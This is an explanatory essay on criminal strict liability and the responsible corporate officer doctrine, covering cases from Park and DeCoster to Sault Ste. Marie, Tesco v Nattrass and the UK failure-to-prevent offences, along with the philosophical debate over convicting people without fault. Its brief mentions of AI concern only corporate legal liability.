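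Frankfurter thought that Congress had wanted to toughen the law and would not have quietly exempted most of the people involved in violations. This is a fair point about officers who order or carry out a bad shipment, but it is less convincing about Dotterweich. The deleted clause covered only officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, and a Senate report had explained that the clause would spare those who gave lawful instructions that subordinates carried out unlawfully. The Court thus imposed wider liability than the clause Congress had considered and dropped.

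### What the government must prove under Park

In *Dotterweich*, the Court held that officers could be liable, but left open what an officer had to have done or failed to do. It returned to that question in *United States v. Park* (1975), the leading case on the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found similar conditions, including mouse droppings in the room where meat hung. The FDA wrote again in January 1972. When inspectors came back in March, the building was cleaner, but they still found rodent-contaminated food.

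Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. He said he consulted the company's head lawyer when he received the January letter, and the lawyer told him the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem. Park did not think he could have done anything more constructive. But he conceded that he was responsible for the whole operation and that the Baltimore trouble showed the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

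The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Under its test, the government must prove a violation of the Act and then prove three things about the officer:

- his position gave him responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly;
- that authority extended to the particular situation, since a senior title is not enough;
- he failed to prevent or correct the violation.

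The government need not prove that the defendant knew of the violation or took part in it. The law treats his failure to use his authority as "causing" the offence.

An officer can answer that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. This evidential burden is lighter than the reverse burden on a British employer or food seller. But the defence is narrow. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" and excuses only a failure to do what is "objectively impossible". The Court suggested that even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of basic filth. The 1970 letter badly weakened Park's defence because it had warned him that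 his system of delegation might fail.

It is unclear whether an officer who took reasonable care but could have done more can be convicted. Justice Stewart, dissenting, read the majority as requiring negligence and agreed with that standard, but objected that nobody had explained it to the jury. The trial judge had told jurors to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find him guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. The majority neither accepted nor rejected the word "negligence".

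### Purdue's executives lose their careers

Penalties under the doctrine can be far larger than a $250 fine. In 2007 Purdue Frederick, a company that marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding it with intent to defraud or mislead. The company had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Its president, Michael Friedman, its chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and its former medical chief, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour version as responsible corporate officers, without admitting that they had known of the false claims. A federal judge sentenced each to three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and together they paid $34.5 million.

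The federal health department then excluded them from Medicare, Medicaid and other public health programmes, which in practice bars them from most jobs in the drug industry. It first set the period at 20 years and later reduced it to 12. In Friedman v Sebelius (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the department could exclude the men, because their offence related to fraud even though nobody had proved that they committed fraud themselves. The court told the department to reconsider the 12-year period, because the department had not properly explained why it was so much longer than in earlier cases.

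These consequences fell on the individuals, as Frankfurter had wanted, but they did not stop the business from breaking the law. In 2020 the related company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal felonies over its opioid sales, for conduct dating back to May 2007, the month of the earlier pleas.

### Three months in prison over eggs

*United States v. DeCoster* (2016) concerned whether an officer could go to prison on this basis. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often from 2006 onwards. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and that test was negative. Officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill in 2010. Inspectors found rodents in the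 laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

The company pleaded guilty to two felonies, bribing an inspector and selling eggs with false dates, and to selling contaminated eggs. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to selling contaminated eggs, as responsible officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government agreed that its investigation had found nobody at the company who knew. The judge still sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He called their safety procedures "egregious" and found that they had ignored the positive tests and known that employees were dishonest with inspectors.

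The federal appeals court upheld the sentences two to one, and in 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts. Earlier cases allowed Congress to omit a mens rea requirement if the penalty was relatively small and the conviction did not gravely damage the offender's reputation. She thought that three months for a misdemeanour met both conditions, and noted that the men faced no known civil sanctions beyond their sentences. Purdue's executives had faced such sanctions.

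Judge Gruender agreed with the result, but only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read Park as requiring negligence before an officer could be convicted of a subordinate's violation. Judge Beam dissented. He pointed out that federal rules did not require the company to test its eggs until July 2010, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. He believed that imprisonment without a guilty mind violated the constitutional right to due process.

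Both judges in the majority relied on findings that the DeCosters knew or should have known of the risks, so the decision is poor authority for jailing an officer who had taken reasonable care. It therefore gives limited support to business groups' fear of a broader precedent. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, had argued in its brief that every executive could now reasonably fear prison for acts outside his or her control. As Murphy noted, an appeals court had already upheld a three-month prison term for another company president in 1943, also over eggs.

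### Prosecutors choose the defendants

Prosecutions of this kind are rare. Official conviction figures do not count them separately, because a responsible officer faces the same misdemeanour charge as anyone else who ships adulterated goods, but lawyers who discuss the doctrine keep citing the same few cases. Besides Purdue and Quality Egg, these include the prosecution of four executives of the device maker Synthes, who received prison sentences of between five and nine months in 2011 over unauthorised trials of a bone cement. The FDA thought it was underusing the power, and in 2010 its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told a senator that the agency planned to bring more misdemeanour cases against company officials.

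The following year, the agency published criteria for choosing which officials to prosecute. Staff were to consider the official's position and authority, as Park requires. They were also to consider whether the violation was serious, obvious or widespread, whether it harmed or threatened the public, and whether it was part of a pattern or followed ignored warnings. The official's knowledge of the violation was relevant but not necessary.

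Critics object that most of these criteria are not part of the offence. Almost any large food company will sometimes ship something adulterated, and somebody senior will usually have had authority to prevent it. The statute therefore makes many people liable, and officials decide which of them deserve to be convicted. Murphy made this complaint in 1943, writing that a person's liberty should not depend on the "variable attitudes and opinions" of those who enforce the law. Internal criteria do little to help the accused, because a court will not acquit an officer on the ground that the FDA departed from its manual.

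Defenders can reply that prosecutors select cases under every criminal statute and have mostly chosen well here. The criteria direct them towards officers who ignored warnings, much as British factory inspectors considered a firm's whole record before going to court. Park had received a letter about rats, and the DeCosters had four years of positive tests. Frankfurter's trust in prosecutors looks reasonable given the cases they have brought, although these are mainly cases they thought they could defend in public.

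Even so, it matters who decides whether an officer was at fault, and by what standard of proof. The DeCosters agreed, as part of their pleas, that the judge could sentence them on facts he found more likely than not. The appeal court therefore upheld their prison terms on a finding of negligence that never had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. In 1948 the Senate voted to make fault a condition of criminal liability under the Act, by limiting it to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses removed the amendment before the bill became law.

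## How did courts and legislatures limit strict liability?

Most of the statutes that judges enforced strictly described a forbidden act and a penalty but did not mention fault, so courts had to decide whether the offence required it. Judges came to presume that the legislature wanted proof of mens rea unless there was good reason to think otherwise. Where that presumption was rebutted, courts in several countries let the accused avoid conviction by showing reasonable care. Legislatures wrote similar defences into many statutes, and since 2010 the British Parliament has built a new kind of corporate crime around such a defence.

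### Sayre's categories and his penalty test

The American name for these crimes comes from *Public Welfare Offenses* (1933), an article by Francis Bowes Sayre, a law professor at Harvard. Sayre collected decisions in which courts had convicted people without proof of mens rea. He sorted them into eight rough groups, which the U.S. Supreme Court later listed:

- illegal sales of alcohol;
- sales of impure food or drugs;
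- sales of misbranded goods;
- breaches of narcotics laws;
- criminal nuisances;
- breaches of traffic rules;
- breaches of other motor-vehicle laws;
- breaches of general regulations for public safety, health or well-being.

The last group could include almost anything, so courts could not use the list to decide where strict liability should end. Sayre relied instead on the purpose of the offence and on its penalty. If the maximum was something like a $25 fine, he thought conviction without fault was sound, particularly where enforcement depended on prosecuting large numbers of people. If the accused could go to prison, he thought the court should at least let him prove that he was not at fault. The Supreme Court had already gone too far by that test in Balint, since the narcotics offence carried up to five years in prison.

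In *The Resurgence of Mens Rea* (1989), Singer disputes Sayre's history of strict liability. Sayre traced the doctrine to the Woodrow tobacco case and to the dangers of industrial life, but Singer points out that Woodrow concerned tax and that no court cited it for the next fifty years. He argues that nineteenth-century English law let most truly innocent traders escape. The warranty defence in the 1875 food Act partly supports him, although it did not protect an innocent seller who had no warranty.

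### The English presumption of mens rea

Sherras v De Rutzen (1895), which revived Woodrow, also limited it. A publican had served a policeman who was on duty but had taken off the armlet that showed it. The court quashed the publican's conviction, even though the licensing statute used "knowingly" in a neighbouring provision but not in this one. Mr Justice Wright said that every offence is presumed to require mens rea, but that the statute's words or subject matter can displace the presumption. He observed that if knowledge were irrelevant, no amount of care could have prevented the publican's conviction.

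Eleven years earlier, in Cundy v Le Cocq, judges had convicted a publican who sold alcohol to a drunken man without noticing his condition. The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the wording of the statute, but they make more sense as a judgement about what a publican can find out. He can watch his customers for signs of drunkenness, but he cannot see whether a policeman without an armlet is on duty.

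This reasoning became an explicit test in the Privy Council's *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962), an appeal from Singapore to judges in London. In May 1959 a minister signed an order prohibiting Lim Chin Aik from entering Singapore. The prosecution had no evidence that anyone had published the order or told him about it. A magistrate still fined him $1,250 for remaining in Singapore, reasoning that the order took effect whether or not he knew of it.

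The Privy Council quashed the conviction. Lord Evershed accepted that courts often infer strict liability from statutes that regulate an activity, such as selling meat, for the public welfare. But even for a grave social evil, the court also had to ask whether strict liability would help to enforce the rules. For that, the accused had to be able to do something to promote compliance, such as supervising staff, inspecting goods or improving his business methods. Otherwise, the Privy Council said, the law would merely be finding "a luckless victim". On this reasoning, a strict-liability offence of deploying an unsafe AI system would make sense only if developers had some practical way to prevent the harm.

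Stephanie Sweet was in a similar position to Lim. She was a teacher who rented a farmhouse near Oxford, let out the rooms and returned occasionally to collect her letters and the rent. Police found cannabis there while she was away. Magistrates fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking it, although the prosecutor conceded that she had not known about the smoking. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords held that mens rea is an essential part of every offence unless there is some reason to think Parliament intended otherwise. The judges read "purpose" in the statute to mean the purpose of whoever managed the house, and quashed her conviction.

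Lord Scarman listed these principles in the Privy Council's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984). The presumption of mens rea applies to statutory offences and is especially strong for those that are "truly criminal". Only clear words or a necessary implication can displace it, and only where the statute deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Even then, the presumption stands unless strict liability would promote the statute's aims by making people more vigilant.

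The accused in Gammon had worked on a Hong Kong building project that partly collapsed, and were charged with deviating materially from the approved plans. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* notes that there was no evidence they had realised the change was material. The Privy Council held that the prosecution did not have to prove they had, although the offences carried up to three years in prison. Sayre would have treated that penalty as a strong reason to require fault, but Lord Scarman thought that a legislature worried about collapsing buildings could reasonably want both strict liability and heavy penalties.

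English judges have since made the presumption of mens rea harder to displace. In B v DPP (2000), which was not a regulatory case, the House of Lords held that an implication must be "compellingly clear" to rebut it. The outcome still depends heavily on the individual court. In *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010), a public health case in the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal, Mr Justice Bokhary began by rejecting the reasoning of both courts below.

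### Morissette's scrap metal and Staples's rifle

While deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in December 1948, a Michigan scrap collector named Morissette loaded his truck with three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings. He flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84, all in daylight. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly converting government property, which means treating it as his own. He said he had thought the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge ruled this irrelevant and would not let his lawyer argue it to the jury.

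The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1952. Justice Jackson explained why regulatory offences had developed differently from theft. They usually involve neglect rather than aggression, and often create a danger without injuring anyone. The accused can normally avoid a breach by taking the care society may fairly expect of someone in his position. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does little damage to his reputation. Theft has none of these features, and American courts had always required intent for it. Jackson reasoned that when Congress put an old crime into a statute without mentioning intent, it meant to keep the intent requirement.

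Jackson also criticized Balint, in which Chief Justice Taft had said that courts could drop mens rea where requiring it would obstruct a statute's purpose. Jackson pointed out that requiring intent obstructs any statute's purpose if one assumes that the purpose was to convict without it. Singer similarly objects that Taft's argument would apply even more readily to murder or theft.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) extended the presumption to a crime that Congress had created. Federal agents found that Staples's AR-15 rifle, normally semiautomatic, contained parts from a military M-16 and could fire repeatedly with one pull of the trigger. That made it a machine gun, and he had not registered it. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The trial judge told jurors that the government had to prove only that he knew he had a dangerous device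 of a kind likely to be regulated. They convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the government had to prove Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Thomas reasoned that people who handle narcotics or hand grenades should expect strict rules and find out what they require. He thought this didn't apply to guns, because about half of American homes contained one and owning one was generally lawful. Cars are also dangerous and heavily regulated, but he doubted that Congress would want to imprison a driver who didn't know his exhaust system had failed between inspections. The maximum sentence of ten years strengthened the case for requiring knowledge. Thomas also thought the government could manage to prove knowledge, since anyone who fires an automatic weapon soon discovers what it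 is.

Staples shows that even American regulatory offences usually require the accused to know at least that he is dealing with something dangerous. A person who ships acid believing it to be distilled water would not be guilty of breaking the rules on shipping acid, but if he knows it is acid, ignorance of those rules is no defence.

Across the English and American cases, the main considerations are these:

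| Consideration | Favours strict liability | Favours mens rea |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the offence | A new regulatory statute | An old common-law crime, such as theft |
| Activity | A trade or dangerous product whose handlers should expect rules | Something ordinary people do lawfully |
| Power to comply | The accused could have prevented the breach with care | The accused had no practical way to comply |
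| Penalty | A small fine | A long prison sentence |
| Stigma | Little | Enough to mark the offender as a criminal |
| Wording | "Knowingly" appears in nearby sections but not in this one | The offence contains a word that implies intention or purpose |
| Proof | Having to prove knowledge would defeat enforcement | A jury could readily infer knowledge from the facts |

No court has fixed the weight of each consideration. In *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), a case about food, the Third Circuit refused to confine strict liability to less shameful offences, and stressed widespread injury and difficulty of proof instead. Hopwood (2022) cites *Dean v. United States* (2009), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year minimum sentence for a bank robber whose gun had gone off, apparently by accident. The Court did not require mens rea for the discharge. The textbook chapter *General Principles*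 says that federal judges have "toyed casually and unsystematically" with strict liability, which makes their decisions hard to predict.

### Reasonable mistake in Australia

Under the presumption of mens rea, a court must either require the prosecutor to prove what the accused knew, which may be impossible, or convict people who could not have known. Australian judges adopted an intermediate rule early on. In Proudman v Dayman (1941), a case about allowing an unlicensed person to drive, Justice Dixon held that the prosecutor need not prove the accused knew the driver had no licence. He also held that "an honest belief founded on reasonable grounds" that the driver was licensed would be an excuse.

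In He Kaw Teh v R (1985), customs officers at Melbourne airport had found more than two kilograms of heroin in the false bottom of He Kaw Teh's bag. The High Court of Australia held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the drugs, mainly because the offence carried a possible life sentence. The court also settled who bears the burden of proof for lesser offences to which the Proudman defence applies. The accused has only an evidential burden, so once there is evidence of an honest and reasonable mistake, the prosecution must disprove it.

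Australia's federal Criminal Code largely settles whether an offence requires fault. If an offence does not mention fault, the Code requires intention for the accused's conduct and recklessness for the circumstances and results, unless Parliament has expressly labelled the offence, or part of it, as strict or absolute. The government's drafting guide adds a test similar to Sayre's penalty test. It generally reserves wholly strict liability for offences that carry no imprisonment and only a modest fine, with a lower limit on the fine for absolute liability.

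The Australian defence is narrower than a defence of reasonable care. Under the Code, the accused must have considered the facts and reached a mistaken but reasonable belief. A shopkeeper who reasonably but wrongly concluded that her milk was safe could rely on the defence. If she had never thought about the milk, or had known of the danger and done everything possible to avert it, the defence would fail because she had no mistaken belief.

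### Sault Ste. Marie and the burden of proving care

In 1970 the Ontario city of Sault Ste. Marie hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its refuse. Cherokee buried freshwater springs under fill at a site beside Cannon Creek and piled rubbish on top, to within twenty feet of the creek. The water became polluted. A court convicted Cherokee, and prosecutors also charged the city under a statute that made it an offence to discharge, cause or permit pollution.

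The first judge acquitted the city because Cherokee was an independent contractor. A second judge treated the offence as one of strict liability and convicted the city. Two appeal courts then held that the prosecution had to prove mens rea. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), where Justice Dickson wrote for a unanimous court.

Dickson doubted the main argument for absolute liability, that it makes people more careful. He said there was no evidence for this, and asked why someone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that they would not count as a defence. He was equally unconvinced that inquiring into care would waste the courts' time, since judges already heard the same evidence when deciding the sentence. But he accepted that prosecutors could hardly ever prove wrongful intention in regulatory cases. He therefore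 divided offences into three classes:

- In true crimes, the prosecution must prove intention, knowledge or recklessness.
- In strict-liability offences, the prosecution proves the forbidden act, and the accused can avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent.
- In absolute-liability offences, care is no defence.

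Regulatory offences are presumed to be strict-liability offences unless the legislature has clearly chosen otherwise. The textbook chapter *Absolute Liability Offences* describes this as a judge-made presumption against absolute liability. It applies alongside the presumption of mens rea, which still covers true crimes.

Dickson gave two reasons for making the accused prove reasonable care on the balance of probabilities. First, the accused normally knows what precautions it took and has the evidence, especially if it is "a large and complex corporation". Second, he thought the burden fair because the alternative was absolute liability, which allows no defence. The second reason is weaker because absolute liability was not the only alternative. Some Ontario judges had already required prosecutors to prove a lack of reasonable care under the same pollution statute.

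Under the judgment, an employer charged over an employee's act must show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. Hiring a contractor does not necessarily remove responsibility. A householder who pays for rubbish collection has not caused or permitted pollution if the collector tips the rubbish into a river. A large company that gives industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor would probably be in a very different position, and so would a city with the power to supervise the work. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had yet considered whether Sault Ste. Marie had taken reasonable care.

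Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* describes how Canadian courts, legislatures and businesses widely adopted the new defence. But the defence rested on a presumption about what legislatures intended, so a legislature could override it.

### Canada's constitutional limits

That changed in part after Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. Section 7 of the Charter forbids the state to take away a person's liberty except in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". A British Columbia law made driving while banned or suspended an absolute-liability offence with a minimum sentence of seven days in prison, so a driver could go to jail without knowing he was suspended. In the BC Motor Vehicle Reference (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held the law invalid because a legislature cannot combine absolute liability with imprisonment.

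This gave Sayre's penalty test constitutional force in Canada, but only for absolute liability, the most severe form. Legislatures could still create absolute-liability offences punished only by a fine, and could allow prison for strict-liability offences as long as the accused could plead reasonable care.

Wholesale Travel (1991) tested the burden of proof. Prosecutors had charged a travel company that offered holidays at "wholesale prices" with misleading advertising, an offence carrying up to five years in prison. An advertiser could avoid conviction by proving that it had made an error despite taking reasonable care, but only if it had also promptly published a correction. The judges unanimously struck down the correction requirement because a careful advertiser could have gone to prison for not discovering its mistake in time.

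The judges upheld the reverse burden by five votes to four. Justice Cory reasoned that a company that chooses to enter a regulated business accepts its conditions, and that consumers need protection from risks they cannot control. He also thought that prosecutors could rarely prove negligence from outside the company. Chief Justice Lamer replied that the law could instead presume negligence unless the accused produced enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt. Under his proposal, the company would still have had to reveal what precautions it took.

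The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result for workplace safety in R v Davies (2002), upholding the 1974 Act's reverse burden.

### What a careful seller must prove

British legislatures have generally written the defence into the statute instead of leaving it to judges. Section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 makes its due-diligence defence easier for some sellers to prove. A shop that neither prepared nor imported the food has enough if it shows that:

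- somebody outside its control caused the problem, or supplied the information it relied on;
- it carried out reasonable checks on the food, or could reasonably rely on its supplier's checks;
- it neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it was committing an offence.

If the shop did not sell the food under its own name or brand, it does not have to prove that it made any checks, as long as it could not reasonably have known of the problem. A supermarket selling its own-brand pies therefore has more to prove than a corner shop selling another company's. A seller who wants to blame another person must normally name that person to the prosecutor at least seven days before the hearing, so that officials can pursue whoever was responsible.

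The amount of checking required of a seller depends on its resources. In Garrett v Boots (1980), the chain of chemists had sold pencils whose coating contained too much lead. Boots had told its suppliers about the legal limit and obtained their assurances, but it had not tested any pencils. The court decided that a large retailer should have taken random samples, but accepted that a village shop might reasonably do less. A supplier's assurance could no longer protect a large firm the way a written warranty had protected a Victorian grocer.

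### How Tesco blamed its store manager

The defence is more complicated if the careless person works for the accused, as in Tesco v Nattrass (1971). When a Tesco store ran out of reduced-price packets of washing powder, an assistant put out full-price ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement recorded that the special offers were in order without checking them, and a customer had to pay a shilling more than the advertised price.

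Magistrates convicted Tesco under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 and fined it £25. To use the Act's defence, the company had to prove that the offence was due to "another person" and that the company had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The magistrates accepted that head office had set up a proper system of supervision, but thought the defence failed because Clement was part of Tesco and had not been diligent.

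The House of Lords disagreed on Clement's position. A company's own acts are those of its board, its managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers to whom the board has delegated its functions. Clement merely carried out their instructions, so he was "another person" even though he ran the store. Tesco had been diligent because its directors had designed a reasonable system and arranged for superiors to supervise the managers. The judges thought requiring more would mean convicting an employer who had done everything it reasonably could.

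That argument is fair to the directors, but it weakens the statute. Customers deal with the store, and if a breach there counts against the company only when senior management is at fault, head office has less reason to make sure store managers follow instructions. Dickson cited Tesco's case with approval in Sault Ste. Marie and likewise asked whether those directing the company had been diligent. He also required them to make the system work in practice, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

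Later courts avoided the result where they could. In R v Gateway Foodmarkets (1997), a supermarket employee fell through an open trapdoor. The company argued that any failure had been at store level and that head office had taken reasonable care. The Court of Appeal upheld the company's conviction under the 1974 Act. The Act requires the employer to ensure safety, so if nobody takes a precaution on the employer's behalf, the employer has failed to take it. The wording of a duty can therefore matter as much as whether a defence exists.

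### Failure-to-prevent offences

The same weakness appeared with bribery, a more serious offence. A sales agent might pay a foreign official to win a contract, while the directors who benefited knew nothing about it or deliberately avoided asking. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 allows a court to convict the company for failing to prevent the bribe, and section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applies the same approach to fraud.

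| | Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be guilty | Any company or partnership formed in the UK or doing business there | Large organisations only: those meeting two of three tests (more than 250 staff, £36 million turnover or £18 million in assets) |
| Underlying wrong | A person performing services for the organisation bribes somebody | An employee, agent, subsidiary or other person performing services for it commits a listed fraud offence |
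| Intended benefit | Business, or a business advantage, for the organisation | A benefit to the organisation, or to a client the person serves on its behalf |
| Defence | "Adequate procedures" to prevent bribery | Prevention procedures that were reasonable in the circumstances, or proof that it was reasonable to have none |
| Who proves the defence | The organisation, on the balance of probabilities | The organisation, on the balance of probabilities |
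| Penalty | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine |
| In force since | 1 July 2011 | 1 September 2025 |

Unlike the food offences, these crimes require the prosecutor to prove that the agent or employee committed bribery or fraud, with the intention or dishonesty that those offences require, though a court need not have convicted that person first. The organisation itself needs no mens rea and can be guilty even if its directors knew nothing. Tesco's argument that a mere manager was responsible would not help it, because the offence always involves wrongdoing by somebody else. Reformers have suggested extending the model to AI companies.

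Critics of the Bribery Act worried about the word "adequate" because a procedure that failed to stop a bribe could look inadequate by definition. Parliament chose "reasonable" for the fraud offence, which makes it clearer that a good system may sometimes fail. Official guidance on both offences uses the same six headings: commitment by senior management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring and review.

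The Home Office's 2024 guidance on fraud advises that a company should work out who has the opportunity and motive to commit fraud for the company's benefit, for example a sales team with large bonuses tied to difficult targets. It might then change the bonuses, separate the people who make claims from those who check them, and set up a channel for whistleblowers. Following the guidance doesn't guarantee an acquittal, since a company may still fail if it ignores an unusual risk in its own business. A company can also depart from the guidance and still have reasonable procedures, but the Home Office thinks it will rarely be reasonable to have skipped even a risk assessment.

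Courts have had few chances to test such procedures. The best-known contested case concerned Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment company with about 30 staff. A manager had paid bribes to win contracts. New management discovered the bribes, stopped a further payment and went to the police. At trial in 2018 the company argued that a small firm working from one office did not need elaborate rules. It pointed to its general policies on honesty, financial controls and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts. The jury convicted Skansen, but the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which meant no punishment, because it was by then dormant and had no money. Juries do not give reasons, but the verdict suggests that a company should be able to produce evidence of specific anti-bribery measures.

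The large cases usually ended without a contested trial. Some companies pleaded guilty, including the oil services firm Petrofac, which paid £77 million in 2021. More made deferred prosecution agreements, which a judge must approve and under which prosecutors suspend the charges if the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million in 2017 over conduct that included failures to prevent bribery, and the gambling group Entain agreed to pay £585 million in 2023. Such sums give companies a strong reason to invest in compliance. Companies can learn much less from the agreements about which procedures would have been adequate, because a company that settles has usually given up the argument that its own were.

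It is too early to judge the fraud offence, which covers only conduct since September 2025. A similar offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion came into force in September 2017, and the tax authority did not announce its first charge against a company until 2025.

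## Is it unjust to convict without fault?

Judges limited strict liability mainly because they thought it unfair to convict people who had done nothing wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have given different reasons why it is unfair, and a reform that answers one objection can fail to answer another.

The objections all concern the careful defendant. If a shopkeeper ignores the refrigerator alarm and sells bad milk, she is at fault, and strict liability only spares the prosecutor from having to prove it. The hard case is the shopkeeper who keeps her milk cold and checks her supplier, but still sells a bad carton because of a problem at the dairy that no shop could have found.

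### A fair chance to obey

The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known version of the first objection. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, sets out its steps roughly as follows:

- Punishment is a burden that the state forces on people.
- A state that values freedom should give people as much control as it can over whether they incur that burden.
- It should therefore punish only those who had the ability and a fair opportunity to obey.
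- Someone who took all reasonable care and still broke the law had no such opportunity.

Punishing a person who is not at fault uses her as a means of protecting other people. Herbert Packer, an American law professor, added that people need to be able to plan their lives to stay out of trouble. Without a requirement of fault, he wrote, criminal law "ceases to be a guide to the well-intentioned". Paul Larkin of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes him in *Strict Liability Offenses, Incarceration, and the Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*.

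The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied in 1960 that the accused did have a choice, which she made when she entered the trade. Nobody has to sell milk or make explosives. A person who does so, knowing that the law will hold her liable for the result even if she is not at fault, could have avoided conviction by choosing other work.

This reply is strongest for trades that are dangerous and well known to be regulated, such as drug manufacture. It does not justify convicting Lim Chin Aik, who was simply living in Singapore, and gives little support for convicting Stephanie Sweet, who let out rooms. It would also justify too much. If entering a trade meant accepting any condition attached to it, a legislature could draw lots each year and jail one milk seller in a hundred, and none of them could complain. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) uses the word "lottery" for strict liability, citing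 a criminal law textbook by Andrew Simester and others. The choice of trade shows that the seller had notice of the risk, but whether the risk is fair still depends on how heavy the penalty is and how good the reason for it is.

### Wootton's proposal to consider fault later

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who had sat as a magistrate for decades, thought lawyers were wrong about what courts are for. In *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963), she argued that courts should mainly try to prevent harm, which is the same whatever the offender was thinking. In 1961, courts convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder, and few of those drivers can have meant to kill anyone.

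Wootton thought a guilty mind mattered, but complained that mens rea had "got into the wrong place". In her view, a court should first decide whether the accused did the forbidden act, and only then ask about fault, in order to choose the measure most likely to prevent a repetition. Under this approach, a careless dairyman might need training and a dishonest one might need to lose his business, while the court could leave an unlucky one alone.

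Lord Devlin, a senior judge, objected that leaving the question of fault until sentencing would force a citizen who had done nothing wrong to ask for mercy when he was entitled to an acquittal. Wootton answered that Devlin was assuming conviction leads to punishment. In her system, a conviction would only be a finding that a prohibited act had taken place.

Hart's better answer was that a state can aim to prevent crime and still accept limits on how it does so. It can refuse to torture suspects, for example, even if torture would reduce crime. A rule against punishing people who had no fair chance to obey is one such limit, so it is not illogical to consider fault before conviction. Hart also feared that if every accidental blow were an offence, officials would have a reason to investigate almost anyone.

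Hart's fear about official intrusion applies less strongly to factories, which inspectors have been able to enter since 1833. Regulatory law already works partly as Wootton wanted. Under the 1974 Act, for example, the prosecutor need not prove fault, and the court weighs the company's culpability when it sets the fine. But British courts still call the result a conviction, and the public doesn't understand that word in Wootton's neutral sense.

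### Undeserved censure and the small-fine reply

When a court convicts somebody, it publicly condemns her as a wrongdoer as well as fining her. That condemnation is just only if she deserves it, and a person who took all reasonable care does not. Simester objects, in a passage Larkin quotes, that strict liability leads courts to convict people who are "morally speaking, innocent". Wasserstrom's point about choosing a trade doesn't answer this objection, because even if a seller agrees to risk a false accusation, her agreement doesn't make the accusation true.

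The usual reply is that the fines are small and the convictions carry no stigma. The Australian Law Reform Commission lists this among the standard justifications for strict liability. Larkin (2016), in *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, accepts it for minor matters such as parking. Drivers dislike the fines but treat them as a kind of tax, and nobody thinks worse of a neighbour who has paid one.

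Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Wrong or Merely Prohibited* (2016), asked 396 American adults to read a short story about a crime and rate how much punishment the offender deserved, on a scale from one to seven. Half of the crimes were strict-liability offences in most states, such as speeding, and the rest were similar crimes that require fault, such as reckless driving. In one version of the speeding story, the driver didn't know he was speeding because his speedometer, which he checked regularly, was broken. For the crimes that require fault, an offender's ignorance lowered the rating by about 2.2 points. For the strict-liability crimes, it lowered the rating by only about 0.7 points, and that drop could have been due to chance.

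So people may be fairly willing to punish some rule-breaking without fault, even when nobody has told them that the law is strict. That willingness is not evidence that such convictions carry little stigma. Participants rated the strict-liability crimes as slightly more wrong on average, but the set included incest and statutory rape, so the average is weak evidence of how people judge regulatory offences such as selling bad milk.

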